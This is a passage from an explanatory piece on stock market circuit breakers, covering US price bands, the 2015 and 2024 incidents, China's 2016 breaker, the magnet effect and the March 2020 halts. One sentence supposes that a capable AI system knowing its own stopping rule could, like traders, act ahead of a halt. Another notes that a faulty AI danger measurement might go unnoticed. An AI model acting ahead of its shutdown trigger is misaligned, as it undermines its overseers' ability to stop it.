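| Time | What happens | Reference price | Permitted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Normal trading | $50.00 | $47.50 to $52.50 |
| 11:01:30 | Selling pulls the five-minute average down by 1.6% | $49.20 | $46.74 to $51.66 |
| 11:02:10 | Sellers offer shares at $46.74 and nobody takes them | $49.20 | $46.74 to $51.66 |
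| 11:02:25 | The offers have sat there for 15 seconds, and a pause begins | None | None |
| 11:07:25 | The auction finds no price of $44.40 or more, and the pause goes on | None | None |
| 11:12:25 | With the floor lowered to $42.07, the auction finds a price of $43.40 | $43.40 | $41.23 to $45.57 |

The 15 seconds from 11:02:10 are called a limit state. Trading is still open, and anyone can buy the shares at $46.74, the lowest legal price. If buyers take everything on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw, the limit state ends without a pause. Trading pauses only if shares are still on offer at that price after 15 seconds, so one careless order can no longer halt the stock, as it could under the 2010 rule.

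The auction at the end also has price limits. Its first attempt can set a price as low as $44.40, which is 5% below the edge of the band, and each five-minute extension lowers the floor by the same amount again. In this example the stock has lost 13% in just over twelve minutes. The bands let it fall, but only in stages, with a search for buyers at each one.

Because the reference price moves, a band measures how fast a stock is falling, whereas the market-wide rule measures how far the market has fallen since the previous day's close. A share that loses 1% every minute is never much more than 3% or 4% below its reference price, so it could lose 45% in an hour without reaching the edge of a 5% band and being paused. That may be right for a company with terrible news and plenty of willing buyers, and the market-wide rule exists for the case where everything is falling. Still, anyone choosing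 a reference value has to decide which kind of fall is dangerous, because a rule with a rolling reference value won't be triggered by a slow fall.

Price bands would have worked well against the most extreme price drops of May 6. Procter & Gamble was trading at about $61.65 at 2:40 p.m., and a 5% band around that price would have blocked trades below $58.57. The band would have moved down as the average price fell, but $39.37, the stock's actual low that day, would have remained far below the limit.

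### August 24, 2015

The price bands faced their hardest test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the US market opened, the largest ETF on the S&P 500 was already more than 5% below Friday's close. E-mini futures had fallen 5%, their overnight limit, so traders could no longer use them to gauge how much lower stocks might open.

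InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,278 trading pauses followed, by the SEC's count. Of these, 1,058, or 83%, were in exchange-traded products, mainly ETFs, and 220 were in other securities. The pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products, which paused about three times each on average. The market-wide rule was not triggered because the S&P 500 never fell 7%.

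Funds suffered on August 24 because professional traders had trouble keeping ETF prices in line with the shares the funds owned. Normally, if a fund trades for less than its holdings are worth, traders buy the fund and sell the holdings until the gap closes. They can do this only if they know what the holdings are worth and can trade them. At the opening that day, nearly half of the underlying shares on the NYSE had not begun trading, because the exchange's own safeguards delayed them while specialists looked for a fair price.

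Suppose a hypothetical fund has holdings worth $100 on Friday. On Monday, half of them open 6% lower and the rest don't open. The fund is worth $94 if the unopened half has also fallen 6%, but $87 if that half has fallen 20%. A trader who can't tell how far those shares have fallen, and can't sell them to protect himself, will bid well under $94 or not bid at all. The fund's price then drops to the bottom of its price band and trading in it stops. Traders who were using the fund to hedge their positions in other funds now bid less for those too. According to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, SEC chair Mary Jo White said that some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

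Missing prices can't fully explain that morning's volatility, because an ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently even though Nasdaq's stocks had all opened on time. In addition, 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. But the day exposed a weakness in restricting trading one security at a time when the price of one depends on the prices of others. Each safeguard worked as intended for the individual stock or fund it covered, but some made it harder to price everything connected to that stock or fund.

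The bands also had a flaw that affected stocks that opened without a trade. The first reference price for these stocks was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose a share closed at $50 on Friday, and on Monday the best bid was $20, from one frightened trader, while the best offer was $50. The band would form around the midpoint of $35, and the rules would bar anyone from paying $48, a reasonable price. The price could climb back only through a series of trading pauses.

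The exchanges repaired this in a series of amendments to the price-band plan:

- Amendment 10, in 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price when a stock opens without a trade. In the example, the band would form around $50.
- Amendments 12 and 13, in 2017, dealt with reopening. Until then, other exchanges could resume trading in a paused stock after ten minutes even if its home exchange had not found a price. Now they have to wait for the home exchange, and the bands that follow start from a price its reopening process has set. The exchanges also adopted the common auction procedure in the worked example, with a permitted range that widens in steps.
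- Amendment 18 abolished double-width bands for some stocks around the opening and the close. It took effect on February 24, 2020, as the MWCB Working Group noted, just as markets were starting to fall over COVID-19.

Most of these changes concern where the reference price comes from and how trading restarts. The exchanges kept the basic 5% and 10% widths.

### June 3, 2024

This system depends on the processor publishing the right price bands. On the morning of June 3, 2024, it failed to do so for NYSE-listed stocks, and trading stopped in up to 40 of them, most of which had no problems of their own. The processor's operators said a new software release may have caused the fault.

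Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, cost over $600,000 each, but some traded at $185.10, a fall of 99.97%, before a pause began. The same fault had therefore halted stocks that should have kept trading and allowed trades that correct bands would have blocked. The operators fixed the problem by switching to a backup data center that was still running the old software, and the NYSE cancelled the mistaken Berkshire trades.

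During a pause, people keep acting on the last price they saw, even if it is wrong. While the shares were paused, some customers of Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, saw the incorrect last price of $185 and placed orders to buy at whatever price the market offered. When trading resumed, buying pushed the price above $740,000 within two minutes, and some of the orders went through near that peak. The NYSE declined to cancel those trades. Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers and reported a loss of about $48 million.

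The market-wide rule has a similar weak point, because it relies on one company's calculation of the S&P 500. In 2021, the MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate, independent body also compute the index. A second copy of the same software would offer less protection, since it would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. The backup used in June 2024 helped because nobody had updated it. Stock exchanges find out quickly when their price data is wrong, because a price of $185 for a Berkshire Hathaway share is obviously an error, but a faulty measurement of how dangerous an AI system is might not look odd to anyone.

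### Whether pauses calm a stock

Volatility after a trading pause doesn't show what effect the pause had, because paused stocks were already volatile. A fair test needs to compare them with stocks that were similarly volatile but kept trading.

In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared each halt with a "pseudohalt", a period of the same length at the same time of day when the price had moved just as much relative to the market but trading had continued. On the first full day after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day.

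Exchange officials chose when to halt trading, and they may have halted the stocks with the bigger news. The study still found a separate effect of the halt after allowing for how much press coverage each event received. Press coverage is a rough measure of how much traders had to disagree about, so bigger news could still explain part of the result. But press coverage would have to have missed a lot of news for these figures to be evidence that halts calm a stock.

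How a halt ends seems to matter as well. William Christie, Shane Corwin and Jeffrey Harris studied halts for company news in *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (2002). Some stocks reopened the same day, after dealers had posted prices for just five minutes. The gap between their buying and selling prices more than doubled, and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. Other stocks reopened the next morning, after 90 minutes of posted prices. Their gap hardly changed, and volatility rose much less. These stocks had both an overnight break and a longer period of posted prices, so the study can't show which made the difference. The results do suggest that five minutes is a short time for traders to digest real news.

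Both studies predate the flash crash. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, examines the pauses that followed it. The researchers used Nasdaq's order records and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in paused cases with the change in similar cases without a pause. Pauses tended to break a run of falling or rising prices and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently just because they knew a pause was possible. Hautsch and Horvath concluded that regulators face a trade-off between protection and market quality.

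These results count against one common defense of pauses, that they calm a panicked market, but they don't weaken the other defenses. A band that prevents someone from selling a $60 share for $39 is useful even if trading is turbulent for the next hour.

None of that covers the effect on other stocks, which was the problem in August 2015. James Brugler and Oliver Linton measured this effect in their 2014 paper, *Single Stock Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, using automatic suspensions from July and August 2011. Each suspension ended in an auction whose length varied for reasons unrelated to the stock, which gave them something close to an experiment. When prices were falling, a longer auction left the suspended stock trading worse afterwards, but suspending one large stock limited the spread of erratic pricing to others. In rising markets, suspensions had the opposite effect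 on other stocks.

That looks like the opposite of what happened to American funds four years later, perhaps because of the difference in scale. When one large London stock stops trading, dealers can still price the rest of the market from the stocks that are open. On August 24, so many prices were missing at once that dealers had little to go by.

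## China's four-day circuit breaker in January 2016

China's stock markets had a market-wide circuit breaker for four trading days, from January 4 to January 7, 2016. It closed the market early on two of them, and the regulator suspended the breaker on the evening of the second closure. Many people blamed the magnet effect, the rush to sell before an expected halt. Economists had described the effect in theory long before, but they still disagree about how often it occurs.

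### The rule and the reasons for it

Chinese share prices soared in early 2015 and then crashed. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45% between June and August, according to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. To prevent such swings, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) asked for public comments on a draft rule in September and announced the final one on December 4. After the consultation, it cut the first halt from 30 minutes to 15, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

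If the CSI 300 moved 5% up or down from its previous close, trading in stocks, index futures and options stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the day. According to China Daily (2016), the shorter halt applied to moves before 2:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the normal close.

Two older restrictions stayed in force. No ordinary stock could move more than 10% in a day, and under the "T+1" rule investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them. Because the 10% limit on each stock also kept the index from falling more than 10%, closing the market at 7% could prevent at most about three more points of decline that day. It also stopped everyone who still wanted to sell from doing so.

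### Two short trading days

Investors had reasons to sell on Monday, January 4, that were unrelated to the new rule. New data showed manufacturing had shrunk for a fifth month. A ban on sales by large shareholders, dating from the crash, was also about to expire. Some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017).

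The times below come from Jian and colleagues, except the reopening times, which are each halt time plus 15 minutes. The Chinese market closes for lunch from 11:30 a.m. to 1:00 p.m.

| Event | January 4 | January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Market opens | 9:30 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| Index down 5%, 15-minute halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
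| Trading time before the first halt | 132 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Trading time between halt and closure | Under 7 minutes | About 1 minute |

On January 4, trading volume surged when trading resumed after the first halt, and it peaked in the last minute before the market closed. The train manufacturer CRRC lost 2.8% in those few minutes, about a third of its fall for the day. William Wong, a head of sales trading at one of China's largest brokerages, told Bloomberg that investors had "rushed to the door" because they feared further falls.

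The authorities then ordered state-controlled funds to buy shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016), and the next two days passed without a halt. On Thursday, trading ended for the day after half an hour. It was China's shortest trading day on record, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, calculated that share prices had by then fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December.

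The speed of these falls is less conclusive than it looks. On January 4 the index took 132 minutes of trading to lose 5% and under seven to lose the next 2%, so it fell seven or eight times as fast after the halt as before it. But people kept placing orders and deciding whether to trade during the halt. If those 15 minutes are counted, the index fell about two and a half times as fast after the halt began at 1:12 as before. On January 7 the same calculation shows the fall slowing down, although part of that morning's first 5% may have come from overnight news. Some of the plunge at each reopening may have been 15 minutes of ordinary selling carried out in one or two.

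The trading volume on January 4 is better evidence of a rush. Trading that afternoon was heaviest in the last minute before the closure, when anyone who feared being locked in had the most reason to hurry. A backlog of orders should instead have produced the heaviest trading in the first minute after the halt.

On Thursday night the CSRC suspended the rule, effective the next morning. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the circuit breaker "was not the main reason for the market slump" but had not worked as anticipated, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). He added that its negative effects outweighed its positive ones. According to BOFIT, the regulator also conceded that the rule had amplified volatility.

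Both parts of that explanation can be true. Bad news may have started each fall, and the circuit breaker may have steepened it. The market stayed turbulent until early February, when the circuit breaker was no longer in place, which supports the regulator's first claim.

### Why traders might rush towards a halt

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gives the standard model of the magnet effect. In the model, some traders have no special information about the stock but need to trade for other reasons, such as raising cash. They normally split their trades between two periods, because a large order moves the price against whoever places it. If a halt might cancel the second period, they trade more in the first. That concentrates their selling, which moves the price further and makes the halt more likely.

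An invented example shows the choice each trader faces. Li owns shares worth 100,000 yuan and has to sell them today to repay a loan. Selling everything at once would push the price down and cost her 1,000 yuan. Selling in small lots through the afternoon would cost only 200. If the market closes before she has sold, she misses the payment and has to carry the shares overnight, which she reckons would cost her 4,000. If *p* is the chance of a closure:

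expected cost of waiting = 200 × (1 − *p*) + 4,000 × *p*

Waiting costs more than selling at once when *p* is above 800 ÷ 3,800, or about 21%.

| Index down by | Li's estimate of *p* | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of selling at once | Li's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 390 yuan | 1,000 yuan | Wait |
| 5% | 15% | 770 yuan | 1,000 yuan | Wait |
| 6% | 40% | 1,720 yuan | 1,000 yuan | Sell |
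| 6.5% | 70% | 2,860 yuan | 1,000 yuan | Sell |

Li has learned nothing new about the companies whose shares she owns. With the index down 6%, she sells only because the market may close. Her sale moves the index a little closer to a 7% fall, which raises *p* for the next trader.

Now suppose the only threat is a 15-minute halt, which would cost her 300 yuan in inconvenience. Even if she is certain the halt is coming, waiting costs 300 yuan and selling at once costs 1,000, so she never rushes. The strength of the effect therefore depends on how long people expect to be locked in. The effect also requires traders who know the threshold, can see how close it is and can act before it is reached. A capable AI system that knew its own stopping rule might meet the same conditions.

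In the second part of Subrahmanyam's model, a halt covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders who fear the halt move some of their orders to the smaller market. Prices there become more volatile, while the main market becomes calmer but loses liquidity. Traders may therefore be reacting to an approaching halt even when the main market is calm.

### Why the price falls before a closure

Subrahmanyam's model assumes that some people have to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a magnet effect even without that assumption. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism.

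Two groups of investors trade one stock and a safe bond over a single day. The stock pays a dividend at the end of the day, and news about its size arrives continuously. One group estimates the dividend's growth rate, μ, correctly. The other believes it is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news and falls after bad news, so this group becomes too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad ones. The groups trade because they disagree, and whichever is more optimistic borrows from the other to buy extra stock.

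Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. The optimists can borrow safely because they can sell a little at a time as the price falls, which keeps their debts below the value of their shares.

A circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day if the price falls by a fraction α of its starting value, for example 7%. After that, the optimists can't sell, however bad the news gets. The model assumes that investors will accept no risk of losing everything, and because the dividend could be tiny, any debt might ruin them. The optimists therefore have to repay all their loans by the time the market closes. To do that they must sell shares, and only the pessimists can buy them. The price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to hold that much stock, so at closure it depends only on the pessimists'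 opinion.

Suppose, for example, that the optimists think the stock is worth $100 and own 80% of the wealth, and the pessimists think it is worth $90. The price is about $98 in an open market and $90 at closure, although nothing about the company has changed.

Volatility rises near the threshold because each piece of news now moves the price in two ways. Bad news lowers the expected dividend. It also makes a closure more likely, which pulls the price from $98 towards $90. Good news does the reverse. These wider swings make the price more likely to hit the threshold, which is called the magnet effect.

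Oddly, the effect is stronger when there are few pessimists. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the open-market price would be $95, and it would fall only $5 as closure approached, instead of $8.

Chen and colleagues therefore warned that a regulator who chooses a threshold by counting falls from a period without a circuit breaker will underestimate how often trading will halt, because the rule itself makes large falls more likely.

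In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, so the model describes China's 7% threshold much better than the 15-minute halt at 5%. The model also assumes that the market works perfectly without a circuit breaker, so a halt can do little good, although a tight threshold does make the very largest gaps between the day's high and low rarer.

Theories that assume a flawed market are more favorable to halts. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe work by Greenwald and Stein, who argued that well-informed buyers stay away from a chaotic market because they can't tell what price they will pay. A halt can bring them back. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a falling market to a bank run, which a halt is supposed to contain. But fear of a halt can also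 start a run, and which effect matters more in practice is an empirical question.

### The evidence from China

Jian and colleagues tested minute by minute for a magnet effect in Chinese index futures. They compared the last ten trading days of December 2015, which had no circuit breaker, with the four days that did. They measured how close the CSI 300 was to the 5% threshold on a scale where 0.5 means no change since the previous close and 0 means the index has reached the threshold. A change of 0.1 on this scale is a move of one percentage point in the index.

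They looked for the effect in three forms:

- **A steady pull downwards.** They found none. Even when the index was within one point of the threshold, the price fell in only about half of the following minutes.
- **Rising volatility.** Ordinary minute-to-minute variation did not increase significantly as the threshold came closer.
- **Sudden jumps.** These did become more common. For the main contract, each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%.

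Jumps were also more frequent and larger than in December. The main contract had 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the rule began and 10 in 624 minutes afterwards, and their average size rose from 0.08% to 0.21%. Demand for immediate trades increased before a halt, but the supply of waiting orders did not. In a period without circuit breakers when the index moved far enough that it would have triggered one, closeness to the hypothetical threshold did not predict jumps.

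That comparison is the best evidence that the rule itself had an effect, but it is weak. The main result depends on ten jumps, and the statistical model uses 15 variables to explain them. With so few events, a couple of unusual minutes could change the result. It was also not significant for one of the three futures contracts.

The researchers also wrote that no major economic news arrived during those four days, which is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figures and the expiring ban on sales. To avoid distorting their results, they excluded all data after the first halt on each day, so their test doesn't cover the minutes between the 5% and 7% thresholds, when traders had the most reason to fear a closure.

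### The evidence from other markets

Some researchers study daily price limits instead, such as China's 10% limit on single stocks, because stocks hit these limits far more often than an index triggers a market-wide halt. A stock at its limit can still trade, but not beyond that price, so a seller at the lower limit is stuck only if nobody wants to buy at that price.

Studies of the magnet effect have conflicting results. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites a study of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back near the limit, and another that found a magnet effect in Korean stocks. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reported the opposite of a magnet effect. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) summarizes other studies that found a magnet effect at the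 upper limit but only a weak one, or even a cooling effect, at the lower limit.

That last pattern fits the theory poorly, because traders who fear being locked into a falling stock should rush to sell near the lower limit. Chen and colleagues' model even predicts that a threshold above the current price makes the price less likely to reach it. A strong pull toward the upper limit looks more like excited buying than a rush to sell, although buyers may also hurry for fear of missing out. These findings don't support the model, but a limit on one stock is too different from a market-wide closure for them to refute it.

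Chen and colleagues studied market-wide circuit breakers using S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they compared trading with the market's distance from the nearest US threshold. As that distance shrank, volatility and volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. Volatility rose faster the closer the market came to the threshold.

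All of this fits the model, but the distance to a threshold largely reflects how far the market has already fallen that day. Traders are usually more nervous after a 5% loss than after a 1% loss, with or without a circuit breaker. A convincing test has to compare equally large falls under different rules, and market-wide halts are so rare that researchers have few cases to compare. Sifat and Mohamad add that many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the minutes before a halt.

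### Three suspects

China's rule had low thresholds, a short distance between them, and halts, and critics have blamed each of these for its failure.

The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. Between the start of June and early September 2015, the CSI 300 rose or fell by at least 5% on 20 occasions, by Bloomberg's count, and on half of them it moved more than 7%. The new rule would have stopped trading more than once a week that summer. Hui Chen, the first author of the model above, told Vereckey that China should have set wider thresholds than a calmer market such as the US. Low thresholds explain why the rule stopped trading so soon after it began, but not why selling peaked just before the closure.

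The gap between the two thresholds explains that better. An index that has already lost 5% needs to fall only another 2.1% to be down 7%. Under the current US rule, an index that has just triggered the first halt must fall another 14% before the market closes for the day. In China, the first halt amounted to a warning that the market was about to close, which in the invented example pushed *p* past the point where Li sells. US thresholds had drifted to almost the same levels by October 1997, when prices also fell fastest between the first halt and the closure.

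The T+1 rule may have made this worse by discouraging the buyers a halt is supposed to attract. Anyone who bought at 1:28 p.m. on January 4 had to keep the shares overnight, whether or not the market closed early.

The case against halts themselves is the weakest of the three. During every 15-minute halt in China, a further two-point move would have triggered a full closure, so the Chinese record can't show what a short halt does by itself. In the US, where the next threshold is much further away, studies of March 2020 found no magnet effect at 7%. Unfamiliarity may have mattered too. Zhang Gang, a strategist at a Chinese brokerage, told Bloomberg after the first day that investors needed time to get used to the rule. Robert Kirby had wanted frequent short halts in the US in 1988 for much the same reason. China's four-day trial was too short to find out whether practice helps.

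On this evidence, the narrow gap between the thresholds did the most damage, and because the thresholds were low, the market reached them almost immediately. Wider spacing would have been a simple fix. With the US thresholds, a 7% fall would have triggered one 15-minute halt, and the 10% limit on single stocks would have kept the index from reaching the next threshold, at 13%.

Some researchers would change the trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Chen suggested that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Such triggers would be harder to check, as well as harder for traders to anticipate. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, found that S&P 500 futures prices tended to overshoot, and argued that simple, transparent rules involve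 a trade-off because they keep prices from adjusting to news immediately.

Many exchanges have since chosen to pause trading in a single stock when its next trade would fall outside a set price range, much as US price bands do. Sifat and Mohamad cite the failure of China's market-wide rule as one reason.

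## The four US market halts of March 2020

The thresholds that the SEC approved in 2012 triggered no US trading halt for more than seven years. In 2016, part of an SEC advisory committee, alarmed by China's experience, recommended moving the first threshold from 7% back to 10%, but the exchanges left it at 7%. As COVID-19 spread, the rule halted the whole US stock market four times in eight trading days, between March 9 and March 18, 2020.

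### Eight trading days

The exchanges set up the MWCB Working Group at the SEC's request to study these halts, and the group timed them to the second. The percentages are changes in the S&P 500 from its previous close.

| Date | Index down 7% | Trading time before the halt | Earliest reopening | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 min 13 s | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
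| Thursday, March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 min 44 s | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| Monday, March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 s | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| Wednesday, March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 h 26 min | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Over the weekend before the first halt, deaths in Italy rose and Saudi Arabia announced it would pump more oil, which sent the oil price down by as much as 30%. Futures on the S&P 500 fell 5% overnight, the most the CME then allowed. On Monday, stocks fell far enough to trigger the halt within minutes of opening. After the halt, the index recovered to 5.5% below Friday's close, but it lost those gains before the end of the day.

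Thursday was similar. Health authorities had declared a pandemic, and futures again fell to their overnight limit. After the halt, the market recovered a little, then fell almost to its low by the close.

On Sunday, March 15, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. Futures still hit their limit again, and on Monday the S&P 500 was down 7% one second after trading began. Most stocks in the index had not yet completed the opening auction on their home exchange. The index still showed the fall because it uses prices from all exchanges, a change its publisher made after the chaotic morning of August 24, 2015. Prices recovered during the day, then dropped in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August.

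The fourth halt was the only one that followed a long stretch of ordinary trading. The market rose at first on March 18, began falling at about 10:45 a.m., and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. It kept falling after trading resumed, then rallied.

The index also moved sharply on the days between the halts. It fell as much as 6.07% on March 11 without reaching the threshold, rose 9.3% on March 13 and rose 6% on March 17. If the exchanges had followed the 2016 advice, only the fall of March 16 would have stopped trading.

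### The call line and the tests

On each of the four days, NYSE staff saw that a halt was likely and opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearinghouses before the index had fallen 7%. They kept the call open until every stock was trading again. The CME could therefore ask the NYSE directly what it planned to do. In October 1987, the CME had stopped trading in its futures partly because of a rumor about the NYSE's plans.

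The halt messages stopped trading in all of the roughly 9,000 stocks and funds on time, and in about 900,000 options series. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts, nearly all on Nasdaq's markets. Futures trades made in the minute before CME staff manually halted trading were not cancelled.

Much of this worked because people had practiced it. The data processors tested the system four times a year, and each exchange had to join at least two of the tests. While preparing a 2019 test of the morning after a full-day closure, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in several different ways. They also found that one processor would have rejected the official closing prices on the day of the closure. They fixed both faults in March 2020. No fall has reached the 20% threshold that closes the market for the day, so without the tests the exchanges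 would have discovered these faults only when a real closure happened.

The real halts exposed a weakness that the tests had not. Once futures had fallen by their 5% overnight limit, nobody could tell from them whether stocks would open 6% or 9% lower. The trading firm Optiver reports in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the prices of the futures and the largest S&P 500 fund drifted more than 2% apart, and that volume fell by nearly 90%. Optiver profits from continuous trading, so it has a reason to dislike limits, but the Working Group's predecessor had the same complaint. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also agreed to reopen futures five minutes before stocks after a 15-minute halt, so that traders would have a futures price to consult when the stock auctions began.

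### The exchanges' case that the halts worked

The Working Group reported in March 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were quiet, and with the rest of the turbulent period from February 24 to May 1.

The evidence that the halts did little harm is fairly good. When trading halts minutes after the opening, buyers and sellers might stay away from the reopening auction because they have already used up their orders in the opening one. On the three mornings when this kind of halt occurred, the two auctions together were about as large as the opening auctions of January. All S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each of the four halts. They reopened fastest on March 18. Practice may have helped, although on that day every stock had already been trading for hours and the market had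 fallen gradually.

The Group also counted how often price bands paused individual stocks after trading resumed. In general, more stocks paused for rising too fast than for falling too fast, which fits a rebound better than a continuing panic. Many pauses in falling stocks would have suggested that the market had reopened too soon. Pauses were most common on March 16, when few stocks had opened before the halt.

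The claim that the halts calmed trading depends mainly on quote volatility. For each stock, the Group measured how much the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large on the four days and subsided soon after trading resumed. In the report's detailed analysis, they fell to the level of the wider crisis for most stocks, but its conclusions state that they fell to January's level, which would be a much stronger result.

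Even the stronger version would not show that the halts calmed the market. The SEC pointed out when it reviewed the study that US stocks are normally most volatile just after the opening and settle down during the morning. Calmer trading at 10:30 after a halt at 9:34 would therefore be expected even if the halt had no effect. The three morning halts were also preceded by less than ten minutes of trading in total, which left little to compare with. On March 18 a comparison was possible, and the SEC thought that volatility had risen in some securities after the halt, but it did not attribute the rise to the halt.

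### Did traders rush towards 7%?

The Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect. It argued that the index kept falling after each halt, to four different lows, and so had not been drawn to the 7% threshold. On March 11 the index rebounded before its loss reached 7%, and on March 16 it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold but did not reach it.

This evidence is indirect, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt and the Group looked mostly at prices afterwards. It does count against the idea that fear of the halt alone pushed the index down. In that case, prices should have recovered for good after the halt, but on three of the four days they closed below the threshold. However, traders could have rushed to sell before the halt, and more bad news could then have kept prices down.

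The near miss at 13% is even weaker evidence that traders rush to sell before a halt. From 3:25 p.m. only a 20% fall could stop trading, and the last slide on March 16 began at about that time. The market closed near the day's low, which suggests that the low came during that slide. If so, traders had no reason to rush to sell before the fall reached 13%, because it could no longer trigger a halt.

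*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the World Federation of Exchanges in May 2022, looked directly at the minutes before the halts. Using records of individual trades and quotes, it found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling as a halt approached. This is the better test, but it also has little data to draw on, because on every halt day except March 18 the market reached the threshold within six minutes of the opening bell.

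In theory, there should be little rush to trade before a 15-minute halt. The risk of a rush should be greatest near the 20% threshold, but the Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about it.

### Wider spreads after reopening

The World Federation of Exchanges' study otherwise supports the exchanges. It found that after trading resumed, prices stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. It also compared stocks just inside the S&P 500 with stocks just outside it and found no significant difference, which suggests that index funds did not distort the results. This comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt, because the halt stopped trading in both groups.

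The paper also found that the firms that stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after these halts than after halts in single stocks. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, quoted the paper as finding that bid-ask spreads widened after the halts because these firms faced more uncertainty. According to the paper's own summary, which doesn't mention the wider spreads, trading costs fell. Both could be true, for example if spreads widened but each order moved the price less.

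Li and Yao (2023), academics without ties to the exchanges, found similarly mixed effects. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used difference-in-differences to measure the effect of the halts. Volatility and quoted spreads rose immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, and more buyers came in for the stocks that had fallen the most. Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market despite the initial rise in volatility and spreads.

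A halt is supposed to bring buyers back, so their return is better evidence for the rule than a steadier price would be. Anyone who has to trade in the first minutes bears the cost, because the gap between buying and selling prices is widest then.

Studies of single-stock halts have much larger samples, and they agree about spreads but not volatility. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments traded in the EU between April and December 2016. Spreads widened after a halt, as in March 2020, but volatility was significantly lower. Hautsch and Horvath had found higher volatility after pauses on Nasdaq. Moise (2023), who studied the price-band pauses of the COVID-19 crisis, called the earlier literature on the benefits of circuit breakers conflicting. She also found that the pauses interfered with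 trading and fragmented the market when it was already under stress.

### Four events and no control

All the March 2020 evidence comes from one unusual crisis, a pandemic. Everybody knew the cause, most of the bad news came out overnight or at weekends, and traders had hours to prepare. A crash that began without warning at 2:00 p.m. could go very differently.

Researchers would like to compare the four halt days with equally bad days on which trading continued. The Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7% below its previous close at some point. Four were the halt days, and the other 12 came before price bands existed, in markets that worked differently. The closest comparison from the same crisis is March 11, when the index fell by less than the 7% threshold.

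Governments and central banks were also acting in the same weeks. The day before the fourth halt, the Federal Reserve announced a facility to support short-term lending and the Trump administration backed direct payments to individuals. The market rose 6% that day. Nobody can separate the effect of a 15-minute pause from that of such large measures. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) concluded after two halts that they had produced no "miraculous recovery" but might have slowed the slide. Later studies are not much more conclusive.

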